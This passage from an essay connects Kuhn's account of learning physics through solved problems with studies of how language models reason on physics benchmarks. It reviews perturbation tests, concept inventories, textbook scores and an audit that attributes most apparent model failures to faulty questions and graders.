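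In the history Kuhn traces from Galileo to Bernoulli, Huygens wanted to know how a solid pendulum compares with a small bob on a string. He imagined that the parts of the pendulum came loose in mid-swing and each continued upwards at the speed it already had. Their centre of gravity should then rise as far as it had fallen, as Galileo's ball does.

A uniform rod of length L, hung from one end and released from the horizontal, shows how solving a problem builds physical understanding. When the rod passes the vertical, turning at a rate ω, its centre has fallen L/2. A part at distance r from the pivot moves at speed ωr, fast enough to rise ω²r²/(2g) on its own, and the average of this rise along the rod is ω²L²/(6g). Setting that average equal to the centre's fall gives ω² = 3g/L. The same reasoning for a bob on a string of length l gives ω² = 2g/l. The two rates are equal at this and every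 other angle when l = 2L/3, so a 1 m rod swings in time with a bob on a 67 cm string.

Bernoulli then treated the water in a jet as another set of loose parts. When a little water leaves a tank through a small hole at depth h, the center of mass of all the water falls as far as it would if that small amount had dropped from the surface to the hole. Each particle leaving at speed v could rise by v²/2g. If this rise equals the drop h, then v = √(2gh), which is also the formula for the block on a smooth incline. A tank of water looks nothing like an incline or a rod, so a similar appearance could not have led him to this approach.

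In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn compares the knowledge gained from solving problems to what a child gains from a puzzle with animals hidden in a drawing of bushes. Once the child has found the animals, the picture looks permanently different. Kuhn also imagines a boy called Johnny learning to tell swans from geese and ducks on a walk through a zoo with his father. Johnny points at birds and names them, and his father corrects him. By the end of the afternoon Johnny names them correctly, though he may still be unable to say what defines a swan.

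Kuhn resisted the obvious question of how two problems are alike, because a full answer would be a rule, and doing problems would then only be practice in applying it. He doubted that scientists have enough such rules to explain what they do. An outsider could invent rules that fit scientists' past practice, but different sets of rules can fit the same practice. Kuhn's example is Ohm's law, I = V/R. Resistance might mean voltage divided by current, or it might mean whatever a Wheatstone bridge (an instrument for measuring resistance) shows. Both definitions might fit everything a group of physicists has done so far. But if someone then found that the ratio of voltage to current changes at high voltage, the first definition would imply that the resistance had changed, and the second that Ohm's law had failed. A language model's past answers can likewise fit different rules, so they leave its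 next answer in doubt.

On this view, recognition is part of physical reasoning, provided the solver matches deep structure and notices when a likeness fails. In Kuhn's everyday example, you see a woman going into a shop and immediately take her for your mother, then realise she can't be because she has red hair. Similarly, a solver that sees a slope as like a pendulum and then checks for friction is reasoning about physics, even if it can't explain why the likeness came to mind.

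### Apparatus, teachers and false likenesses

It is not clear how much of this carries over to a learner that has only text. Kuhn writes that "nature and words are learned together", and the students he describes also learn from instruments such as the calorimeter and the Wheatstone bridge. Someone who knows a circuit can read its ammeter as a current, while a layman sees only a needle on a scale.

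This objection is weaker than it looks for ordinary homework, because Kuhn allowed that students can acquire the ability with pencil and paper as well as in a laboratory. An exercise already describes the physical situation in words, so a model could learn which descriptions call for the same treatment without ever having handled a pendulum. The objection is stronger when nobody has written the description yet and the solver must decide what to measure and what to ignore.

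Students also have teachers. Kuhn was working on a computer program that would learn likenesses by placing similar inputs close together in a space, much as neural networks do today. He stressed that someone must tell the program which inputs belong together, just as Johnny's father has to name the birds. Worked solutions give a language model similar help by showing which law applies to which situation. Reinforcement learning with checked answers gives the model less information, because it marks each answer only as right or wrong, and sometimes marks an answer right when the reasoning behind it was bad.

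The most damaging possibility is that the learner picks up the wrong similarity between examples. If every goose Johnny saw was grey, he might sort birds by colour and do very well until he met a white goose. BERT treated logic problems as similar when they had similar numbers of rules. For Kuhn, the safeguard against such mistakes is that physicists have tested their ways of seeing over a long time and passed on the ones that work. But a model trained on examples that physicists chose may not learn the similarity that led them to choose those examples. One way to find out which similarity a solver has learned is to use the crossed problem sets from the studies of students, which put the same objects under different laws.

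Kuhn's case also relies on history and his own memories of studying physics, with no experiment on learners. It is better support for the claim that students need worked problems than for the claim that problems are enough. Kuhn gives a persuasive account of how physicists come to apply a law to a new situation. The argument from variety has no good account of this, but it is easier to test because a researcher can control how varied the training problems are.

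### What each view predicts

The view that homework teaches only forms, the argument from variety and Kuhn's account lead to different expectations about language models, and problems with a changed physical law are a good way to tell them apart. If a model has learned only forms, it should give the usual textbook answer. If it has learned a general procedure, as the argument from variety suggests, it should be able to use the new law instead, provided the procedure treats the law as a separate step. If Kuhn's account applies, the model should do poorly when given the new law only in words, and better after a few worked problems. Kuhn wrote nothing about language models, so the last column of the table is an extension of his ideas. A model might also fit one column in mechanics and another in optics.

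| Test | Forms only | Rules from variety | Likeness as understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed surfaces | Accuracy falls when objects or wording change | Accuracy holds if training varied the same features | Accuracy holds where the model has learned the physicists' likeness; errors follow misleading resemblances |
| Unpublished problems | Success only on familiar types | Success on new combinations of familiar parts, failure on new parts | Success when a solved problem is close in deep structure, fading with distance |
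| Changed laws | The usual textbook answer | Success if the law is a separate, replaceable step | Weak from a statement of the law, better after worked examples |
| Controlled training | Gains only on the types in the training set | Gains on new combinations once variety is high enough and shortcuts are gone | Gains depend on which examples the model sees together |
| Ill-specified tasks | Failure, since there is no form to match | Little gain, since training gave all the data | Some success by borrowing from similar cases, limited by lack of practical experience |

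## Tests that change how a problem looks

A perturbation test changes a problem's objects, wording or numbers without changing the physics, and measures any drop in a model's accuracy. Accuracy should drop if textbook problems have taught the model only the forms of problems. It should stay about the same if the model chooses principles because the conditions for using them hold.

But accuracy can fall for other reasons. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and new wording can be less clear than the original. A model that gives different answers on different attempts will also fail some of the new versions by chance.

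A steady score is also limited evidence, because it covers only the features that the tester changed. Someone who remembers √(2gh) can solve problem A, the block on the smooth incline, for any length and angle, or with a crate instead of a block. A solver that ignores the word "frictionless" would also pass if the incline is smooth in every version. To detect this, the tester has to make the incline rough, which changes the deep structure and therefore the answer.

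### New numbers

In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on two sets of physics problems. The first has 400 fixed problems at graduate or Olympiad level. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most, 43%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10%. These scores don't represent how models do on graduate physics in general, because the team picked problems that models tended to answer at length and get wrong.

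The second set has 100 easier problems, and a program changes the numbers in each and recomputes the answer. A model's answer counts as correct if it is within 1% of the true value. On average, the models solved 69% of the original problems but only 47% of the same problems with new numbers. The paper reports this drop as 22.5%, meaning percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

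But the two scores are calculated differently. An original problem needs one correct answer, while a changed problem counts only if the model solves every variant of it. A solver with a 90% chance of getting any version right, whatever the numbers, would get five variants right only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The first release of the test had three variants per problem, so the same solver would score 0.9³ = 73% on the changed problems. It would appear to lose 17 points even though the new numbers made no difference to it.

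The same calculation applies to the published scores. OpenAI's o3 solved 79% of the original problems and 51% under the stricter rule. If it had a 79% chance of solving each version of every problem, the stricter rule alone would lower its score to 0.79³, or 49%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 75% to 53%, the calculation gives 42%. All 15 models scored higher than calculated.

The calculation exaggerates the effect of the rule, because a real model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and the rule hardly changes its score on those. A more realistic example is a model that always solves 41 of the 100 problems, never solves 2, and has a 60% chance on each version of the other 57. Without having memorised anything, it would average 75 on the original versions and 53 under the stricter rule, which match Gemini's scores. A model that had memorised some of the original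 answers could get the same two scores. To distinguish between these explanations, the testers could ask each original question three times and require three correct answers, or report the average accuracy on single variants. Without such a comparison, the 22.5-point drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

Zhang and colleagues also think that reinforcement learning makes models cope better with new numbers. Their results give this little support, since OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was trained heavily this way, lost 28 points, more than any other model.

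A larger test on newer models found that changing the numbers had almost no effect. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, took 436 problems from 13 textbooks on atmospheric science, which applies thermodynamics, fluid mechanics and radiation physics. They reworded every problem five times and, for the 346 problems that allowed it, also made five versions with new numbers. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, to 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. Neither rewording nor new numbers made a statistically significant difference to any model, and the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same.

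Ran and colleagues note that they could have missed a small advantage on familiar versions. But their result makes it unlikely that models are reciting the textbooks' answers, since a remembered answer is useless once the numbers change. It doesn't show how the models choose their formulas, because a remembered formula would still work with the new numbers.

### Arithmetic slips and wrong choices

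A model can get problem A wrong in different ways. It might write v = √(2 × 10 × 1.25) correctly but miscalculate the root as 5.5 m/s. Or it might respond to the incline by balancing the forces along it, which is right for problem B, where the block slides at constant speed. Only the second mistake is a failure to choose the right principle, but both get the same mark on a test that checks only final answers.

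One way to find out why a model fails a problem is to give it more help and see when it succeeds. *EngiBench* (2025), a test of engineering problems, includes a version of each problem that supplies the necessary knowledge and another that leaves only the mathematics. For problem A, the first might state that mechanical energy is conserved, and the second might give only √(2 × 10 × 1.25) to calculate. A model that fails the original but solves both of these versions can do the calculation but probably didn't know the principle or didn't think of it.

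Ran and colleagues instead had the models write a short program for each problem, which a computer then ran. This leaves most of the arithmetic to the computer and also helps with repetitive calculations. For example, finding the diameter of a tiny airborne particle requires correcting the drag on it, but the correction depends on the diameter. A solver must therefore guess a diameter, correct it and repeat until the value settles. When the models answered in prose, they often stopped after one round, but the programs they wrote could finish the calculation.

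Even when arithmetic was not an obstacle, the strongest models had trouble choosing methods. When the conditions of a problem ruled out the standard method, they often used it anyway, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. We would expect this error from a solver that matches problems to familiar forms, yet in the same study, changing the numbers and wording had almost no effect. Problems that rule out the standard method must be rare in textbooks, or GPT-5.5 could not have scored 97.6%. A test that changes only numbers and wording will therefore miss this weakness unless the original problems include some of this kind.

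### Irrelevant details

The best-known perturbation test uses school arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79%, for example, although GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did.

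Their most striking result came from adding an irrelevant clause to a question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question gave today's prices and included the fact that they were 10% lower last year, and OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off the bill.

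| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were copying steps from training problems, which contained only the information needed to solve them. Homework-style problems usually contain only the necessary numbers too, so a model trained on them could learn to use every number it is given. This habit would work well on most textbook tests but badly in a laboratory, where most of what a physicist could measure is irrelevant.

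The two parts of the study have held up differently. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the open models on new names and numbers, using statistics that account for the 50 versions of each question not being independent. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared in all four of the other prompt formats they tried. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under a test that some critics prefer. The claim that new numbers expose a lack of reasoning was therefore weakly supported even for the models of 2024.

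Długosz and colleagues did not re-test the irrelevant clauses, which caused much larger falls. Qu and Gomes (2026) did so in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, after rebuilding that part of the test because the original questions are not public. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, fell from 95% to 78%. It scored 90% when the added clauses were harmless descriptions containing the same numbers, and 94% when the added text contained no numbers. The extra length therefore did little harm. The model was misled mainly by clauses that looked as if they belonged in the calculation.

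Qu and Gomes then looked inside Llama 3.3 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers, to find where it went wrong. They ran the model on a question with a misleading clause and replaced its internal representation of the question with its representation of the harmless version. If they did this before layer 22, the model's probability of giving the correct answer recovered completely. By layer 36, the replacement had almost no effect. Other experiments suggest that the model chooses which operations to use between these layers and brings in the numbers at about layer 40. The irrelevant clause therefore seems to disrupt the choice of operations, which happens before the arithmetic.

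They also switched off 297 attention heads in the layers where this choice takes place. Attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. Accuracy on problems that the model had solved before fell to 2%. In 91% of the failures they examined, the model had understood the problem but used the wrong operations or left some out. In one problem, fog rolls over a city 42 miles wide, advancing 3 miles every 398 minutes, so it needs 398 × 14 = 5,572 minutes to reach the far side. Without these heads, the model answered 398. When the researchers instead switched off 297 random heads from other layers, it used the right method but answered 5,570.

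These experiments partly support both views. The model chooses operations in a stage that works across problems with different stories and numbers, so it is doing more than repeating a stored solution. But surface details mislead it at that same stage, as critics of homework-style training would expect. The experiments covered only arithmetic with four operations, and a model may choose a law of physics by a different process.

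Both studies of irrelevant clauses used models from 2024 or earlier, so neither shows how easily such clauses mislead current ones.

### Sorting problems by solution

Perturbation tests check a model's wrong answers for signs of a bad method. The sorting test that Chi and colleagues gave to physics students shows more directly which problems a solver sees as alike. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) gave a version of this test to GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5. He uploaded 60 multiple-choice questions from two introductory physics final exams and asked the model to sort them by how similar their solutions were.

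The model made 18 categories. Those for the first exam included forces and Newton's laws, energy, momentum, rotation and fluids, and those for the second included electrostatics, induction, circuits and optics. None was for ramps, cars or graphs. Kortemeyer describes the categories as topic-oriented and relevant to the solution, and concludes that the outcome is unlike a novice's.

That is a fair description, but the test was easy. Many of the categories could be chapter headings, and the objects in a question often reveal its chapter. A question with a lens belongs under optics, and one with a capacitor probably belongs under circuits. Unlike the problem sets that worked for Veldhuis, Kortemeyer's exams did not vary objects and principles independently. He also reports only one sorting by one model, and no students or physicists sorted the same questions for comparison. The instruction to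 sort by solution is less of a concern, since Chi's students received the same one. A better test would vary objects and principles independently and have the model sort the questions several times, in a different order each time.

Kortemeyer's other example is a small test of whether answers change when they should. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in a lift, and the cable pulls upwards with 9,410 N. The lift and scale have a combined mass of 815 kg, and the task is to find the scale's reading. Everything accelerates together, so the reading is 60/875 of the cable's pull, or 645 N. It doesn't depend on the strength of gravity, so it would be the same on the Moon if the cable pulled equally hard. If a 12 kg toddler takes the woman's place, the reading is 137 N, which is slightly more than a fifth of 645 N because the total mass is also smaller.

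GPT-5 Thinking got all of this right. It worked with symbols first, pointed out that gravity cancels, and checked its results with a second method. Kortemeyer had published a study of this problem about ten years earlier, so the model may have trained on a discussion of it. Still, the solution looks nothing like the plug-and-chug approach he had complained about in students.

The model also scored 27 out of 30 on the first exam and 25 out of 30 on the second. Most of its mistakes involved circuit diagrams or questions where students were supposed to draw light rays with a ruler. Multiple-choice scores need some caution, because a model can work backwards from the options or pick the one nearest to a wrong result. On 670 atmospheric science questions, Ran and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time but calculated an answer within 5% of the correct one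 only 60% of the time. Faulty answer keys account for part of the difference. After the researchers removed them and corrected for guessing, the models still scored 12 to 27 points higher with options than without.

### Describing a concept and using it

Feynman's students in Brazil could state facts about polarised light but didn't recognise it in the light reflected off the bay. Some tests check for the same gap in language models. The model has to describe a concept and then find or use it in an unfamiliar form. These tests involve little or no calculation, so arithmetic errors can't explain a failure.

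*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) presents one such test, PhysiCo, which covers 52 basic concepts such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. In the first part, models saw an encyclopaedia definition with the concept's name removed and chose the name from four options. GPT-4 got 95% right. Human judges also found no factual errors in GPT-4's own descriptions of the concepts.

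The second part illustrates each concept with three pairs of grids made of coloured squares, each pair showing a before and an after. For gravity, an object might fall to the ground or follow a parabola. The model again chooses among four concepts, so guessing gives 25%. On the main test set, people scored 89.5%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 46.5%, and o1 scored 42.5%. GPT-3.5, which had recognised 97% of the written definitions, did no better than chance.

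GPT-4o correctly described the objects and how they changed in 87% of a sample of 60 pairs, which suggests that the models' low scores were not simply due to trouble reading the grids. Giving GPT-4 worked examples with other concepts, or training two small open models on grid puzzles, did not raise scores much.

A more serious difficulty is that the right answer depends on what the person who drew the grids had in mind, such as gravity for a falling block of squares. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tended to look for an exact rule that turned the first grid into the second. This worked well on a separate set of existing grid puzzles, where it scored 55% and every other model scored below 43%. But many PhysiCo grids have no exact rule, and there it scored 29.5%. Part of the gap of about 40 points therefore comes from how models approached the drawings. PhysiCo also tests only whether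 a solver notices a likeness, which matters on Kuhn's account but is just one part of physical reasoning. It doesn't require checking a condition or deriving a result. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap doesn't show how well current ones would do.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can use concepts they define correctly, and calls a failure to do so a "potemkin". For instance, a model might explain what a haiku is but be unable to identify, write or complete one. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, misclassified 28% of examples on average. The concepts came from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, so the results bear on physics only by analogy.

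The paper's scoring makes this figure look larger. When guessing would get half the questions right, the paper doubles the error rate, so that a rate of 1 means guessing. This correction is reasonable, but it turns 28% into more than half, which a reader could easily take to mean that the models got most of the questions wrong.

The argument also assumes that anyone who can define a concept correctly must understand it, so no human would show the models' pattern of mistakes. Feynman's students seem to be a counterexample, as does anyone who has memorised definitions for an exam. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how often people make the same mistakes. Some of its material is also debatable. The examples of psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model might disagree with the experts who labelled these posts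 but still understand the concept.

Another experiment avoided the dispute over labels by having each model produce an example of a concept and then judge whether its example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used the concepts far more consistently, contradicting themselves about 2% of the time, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

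### Concept questions that were not online

Physics teachers use tests, such as the Force Concept Inventory, that are better than coloured grids at testing concepts. These tests have been public for years or decades, and their questions and answers are easy to find online. A model's high score may therefore reflect contamination of its training data.

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* by using a test that had never been online. The test has 21 multiple-choice questions, many with drawings, about how motion looks from a moving or accelerating viewpoint. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each question 30 times.

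| Solver | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 85–86% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% |
| 267 first-year physics students, after teaching | 62% |

The high averages include some complete failures. In one question, a drone flies at right angles to the path of a boat, and the solver has to compare the drone's speed as seen from the boat with its speed over the ground. If the drone moves at 4 m/s and the boat at 3 m/s, someone on the boat sees the drone moving at √(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s. The speed seen from the boat is larger whatever the speeds of the drone and boat. About 84% of students got this right, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning off got it wrong all 30 times, saying it needed to know the speeds to answer. It misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly along the boat's direction, and its physics was correct for that arrangement.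 Turning reasoning on did not help.

Tufino and colleagues read all 1,890 responses and found that most errors were of this kind. Every wrong answer from Gemini 3 Flash came from misreading a picture. The models also tended to choose the same wrong option each time, often one that few students chose, so their errors did not match the usual student misconceptions. One person classified most of the responses, but two people who independently classified a sample of 180 agreed almost completely.

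Wording still had a large effect in one case. The English translation of one question described a frame of reference fixed to a body as "comoving", and GPT-5.2 with reasoning off answered correctly once in 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", the model was right 80% of the time. Both Gemini models were always right with either word. GPT-5.2 had taken "comoving" to mean a frame that matches the body's velocity only for an instant, which is close to how some treatments of special relativity use the term. The ambiguous translation partly explains the errors, but a single word could evidently still mislead a model released in late 2025.

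The question about a pendulum in free fall is the most useful one for distinguishing reasoning from recognizing a problem's form. A bob on a rigid rod is swinging when the whole apparatus starts to fall. To an observer falling with it, gravity has in effect disappeared. Nothing pulls the bob back towards the middle, so it moves round the pivot in a circle at constant speed. Anyone who relies on the word "pendulum" will expect it to keep swinging back and forth. About 31% of the students answered correctly. Both Gemini models answered correctly in all 30 attempts, and GPT-5.2 improved from 60% to 100% when the researchers turned its reasoning on.

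Unlike most perturbation tests, this one keeps the object familiar and changes the conditions, and the models changed their answer accordingly. The question was new to them, but free fall is a standard textbook topic, so they may have trained on similar problems.

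## Unpublished problems and faulty benchmarks

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that has never been online, but Tufino and colleagues' test has only 21 questions, all on one topic. Much larger tests exist, but many use problems that have been in print for years. A model may score well on such a test by remembering the answers, or badly because the test contains mistakes.

### Scores on a published textbook

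Bralin and Rebello took their problems from Halliday and Resnick's textbook *Fundamentals of Physics*. In 2025 they gave OpenAI's o3-mini 408 text-only problems from the first volume, which covers mechanics, waves and heat. They ran each problem five times and counted it as solved only if all five answers matched the book's. o3-mini solved 384 of them, or 94%. In 2026 they reported that the newer o4-mini scored about 90%, averaged over five attempts at 1,203 problems from both volumes. Many of these problems came with figures, and o4-mini averaged 96% on the rest, so its lower overall score doesn't mean it is worse than o3-mini.

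Both sets contain only odd-numbered problems, because the book prints answers only for those. The printed answers made marking possible, but they may also have been in the models' training data, so the scores can't distinguish recall from reasoning.

o3-mini's mistakes are a little more informative. One problem asks how fast two neutron stars are moving just before they collide. The model correctly reached v = √(3.335 × 10¹⁴) m/s, but gave the root as 5.78 × 10⁵ instead of 1.83 × 10⁷. A model reciting the book's answer wouldn't make that slip, so on this attempt it was calculating, though perhaps by a remembered method.

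In another problem, a particle moves counterclockwise around a circle at constant speed. Its acceleration is (6, 4) m/s² at 2 s and (4, −6) m/s² at 5 s, and it completes less than one turn in between. The two accelerations are perpendicular, so the particle makes either a quarter or three quarters of a turn. Because it moves counterclockwise, it makes three quarters of a turn in 3 s, so the period T is 4 s and the radius, aT²/4π², is 2.9 m. o3-mini considered only the quarter turn, which would make the radius 26 m.

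A third failure may have been caused by the problem's wording. The problem gives the starting pressure of some air as a gauge pressure (the excess over atmospheric pressure) but its later pressure simply as "a pressure of 101.3 kPa". In four attempts, o3-mini read the later figure as the actual pressure and got the book's answer of 5.6 kJ for the work done. In another, it read the figure as a gauge pressure and got 1.8 J. Bralin and Rebello noted that the wording might be to blame but counted the problem as unsolved. In both studies, they assumed that the book's answers contained no errors.

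### An audit of six benchmarks

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key and a method of marking. On several physics benchmarks, even the strongest models of 2026 scored badly, which didn't fit the experience of physicists who used those models in their work. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check whether the models had really got the questions wrong.

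The team, most of them at Yale University, examined six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics consist largely of existing exercises and exam questions. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of condensed matter, and CritPt, which covers many areas of current research. Every question has one final answer, and the team used only questions that need no picture. They sorted the faults they found into three kinds:

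- a model error, where the question and answer key are sound and the model is wrong;
- a grader error, where the model is right but the marking program or judge rejects its answer;
- a benchmark error, where the question or the answer key is faulty.

PHYBench's marking program rejected a correct answer to the following problem. Three identical balls, each of weight P, touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope tied round them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball pushes on each lower ball with a force of P/√6, which has a horizontal part of P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3·T. Setting these two horizontal forces equal gives T = P/(3√6), which is what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered. The answer key has √6P/18,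 which is the same value, since multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6P/18. The marking program, which scores how closely the written expressions match, gave the model zero.

Many of the benchmark errors were in questions that were not well-posed, meaning that they did not have exactly one correct answer. One question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The answer key lists 33 nanoseconds, while GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information given was not enough to determine the time.

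In one UGPhysics question, the human answer key repeats a textbook rule where it doesn't apply. The question is about a mass on a spring with friction proportional to its speed. At a strength of friction called critical damping, the mass settles as fast as it can without overshooting. The question asks whether the mass could ever return to its equilibrium position sooner with weaker friction. The key's answer is no, but the correct answer is yes. A mass released from rest under critical damping only approaches the equilibrium position, whereas with weaker friction the mass passes through it. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the question as posed and got yes, though this is only one case.

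### Whose mistakes they were

For HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the team reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question in the first two sets and one attempt in the others. The graders rejected its answers to 250 of the 502 questions. Physics PhD students attributed 143 of these rejections to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and only 12, or about 5%, to model errors.

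On the other two benchmarks, specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, regardless of the model's answers. Including these questions brings the total to 308 faults, of which 19 were model errors.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
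| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not known | 2 |

The figure of 12 is probably a little low. The reviewers recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was faulty, even if the model's answer was also wrong. They also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed about 56, which a third review settled. In 22 of those disputes, one of the two reviewers had blamed the model. If the model was wrong in all 22, and none of them is already among the 12, the total would be 34 out of 250, or 14%, so most of the rejections would still not be the model's fault.

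### Scores after the corrections

Ansari and colleagues report mean@4, a model's average accuracy over four attempts at each question, and pass@4, the share of questions it gets right at least once in four attempts. A model with an 80% chance of getting each question right on each attempt would have a mean@4 of 80% and a pass@4 of 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Mean@4 is the better measure of how far to trust a single answer, while pass@4 is better for judging whether the model can solve a problem at all.

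The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores before and after the corrections, and the corrected scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The "before" figure for CritPt is an average over five attempts instead of four.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol, mean@4 before | GPT-5.6 Sol, mean@4 after | GPT-5.6 Sol, pass@4 after | Fable 5, mean@4 after | Gemini 3.1 Pro, mean@4 after |
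|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% | 84.8% | 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 75.7% | 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 98.0% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% | 78.2% | 54.6% |

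How much these gains mean depends on what the team did with the faulty questions. On HLE-Physics they dropped 86 questions, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and kept 116. The model had already got 104 of those 116 right in the earlier run, so its score was bound to rise. Its earlier score of 47.3% on 202 questions is equivalent to 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of 116, slightly more than the 78.7% it went on to score. Dropping questions could explain the whole gain, so the new score is only as reliable as the judgement that those 86 questions were faulty. The team also didn't check the questions that the model had passed. Some may have wrong answer keys, and some of the passes may be lucky guesses, since HLE-Physics includes multiple-choice questions.

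Dropping questions explains very little of the gain on PHYBench. Even if the model had failed every dropped question, its 26.5 correct answers would be only 30% of the remaining 87. Nearly all of the rise to 90% came from better marking. The old marking had also put GPT-5.6 Sol 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models perform almost equally well.

I find CMT-Benchmark the most convincing of the six. The specialists reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one. They kept the same grader, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61% to 87%.

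CritPt is harder to interpret. Its official answers are secret, so a specialist worked out the answer to each question. The specialists could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves, but if a specialist and the model made the same mistake, the model's answer would count as correct. Some questions clearly needed repair. One asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating whether its formula used Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the 56 questions even before repairs, compared with the 32% that the company Artificial Analysis had reported for all 70. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the evaluation and the choice of questions. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt questions,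 and its Fable 5.1 model then averaged 88%, which supports the higher figure.

The strongest models' low scores mostly reflected faults in the tests, but weaker models find even the corrected tests hard. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, scored 39% on HLE-Physics and 28% on CritPt without tools.

The audit also did not cover how the models reached their answers. A solution can contain a false step and still end correctly, so *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) has reviewers look for the first false step in a solution, even when they know its final answer is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) addresses answers that a model gets by trying candidates or extending a pattern from a few small cases. A model may have used these shortcuts for some of its correct answers in the audit. One of the paper's prompts states that the model will earn credit only if its reasoning shows that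 the answer has to be right.

Like the textbook, half of the audited benchmarks (UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics) use public material, so a model could still get a corrected score of 90% partly from memory. CritPt reduces this risk by keeping its answers secret, and a newer test goes further.

### Fifty problems with no published answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available in print or online. The team asked the specialists for the hardest problems they could think of but, unlike ABench-Physics, didn't favour problems that models got wrong.

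Some of the problems came from specialists' unpublished research notes. More often, a specialist took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it so that the published answer was no help. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because known techniques are enough to solve them. Supervisors often give such problems to new graduate students. A typical one would take a leading expert up to about a day without AI, and physicists from neighbouring fields much longer.

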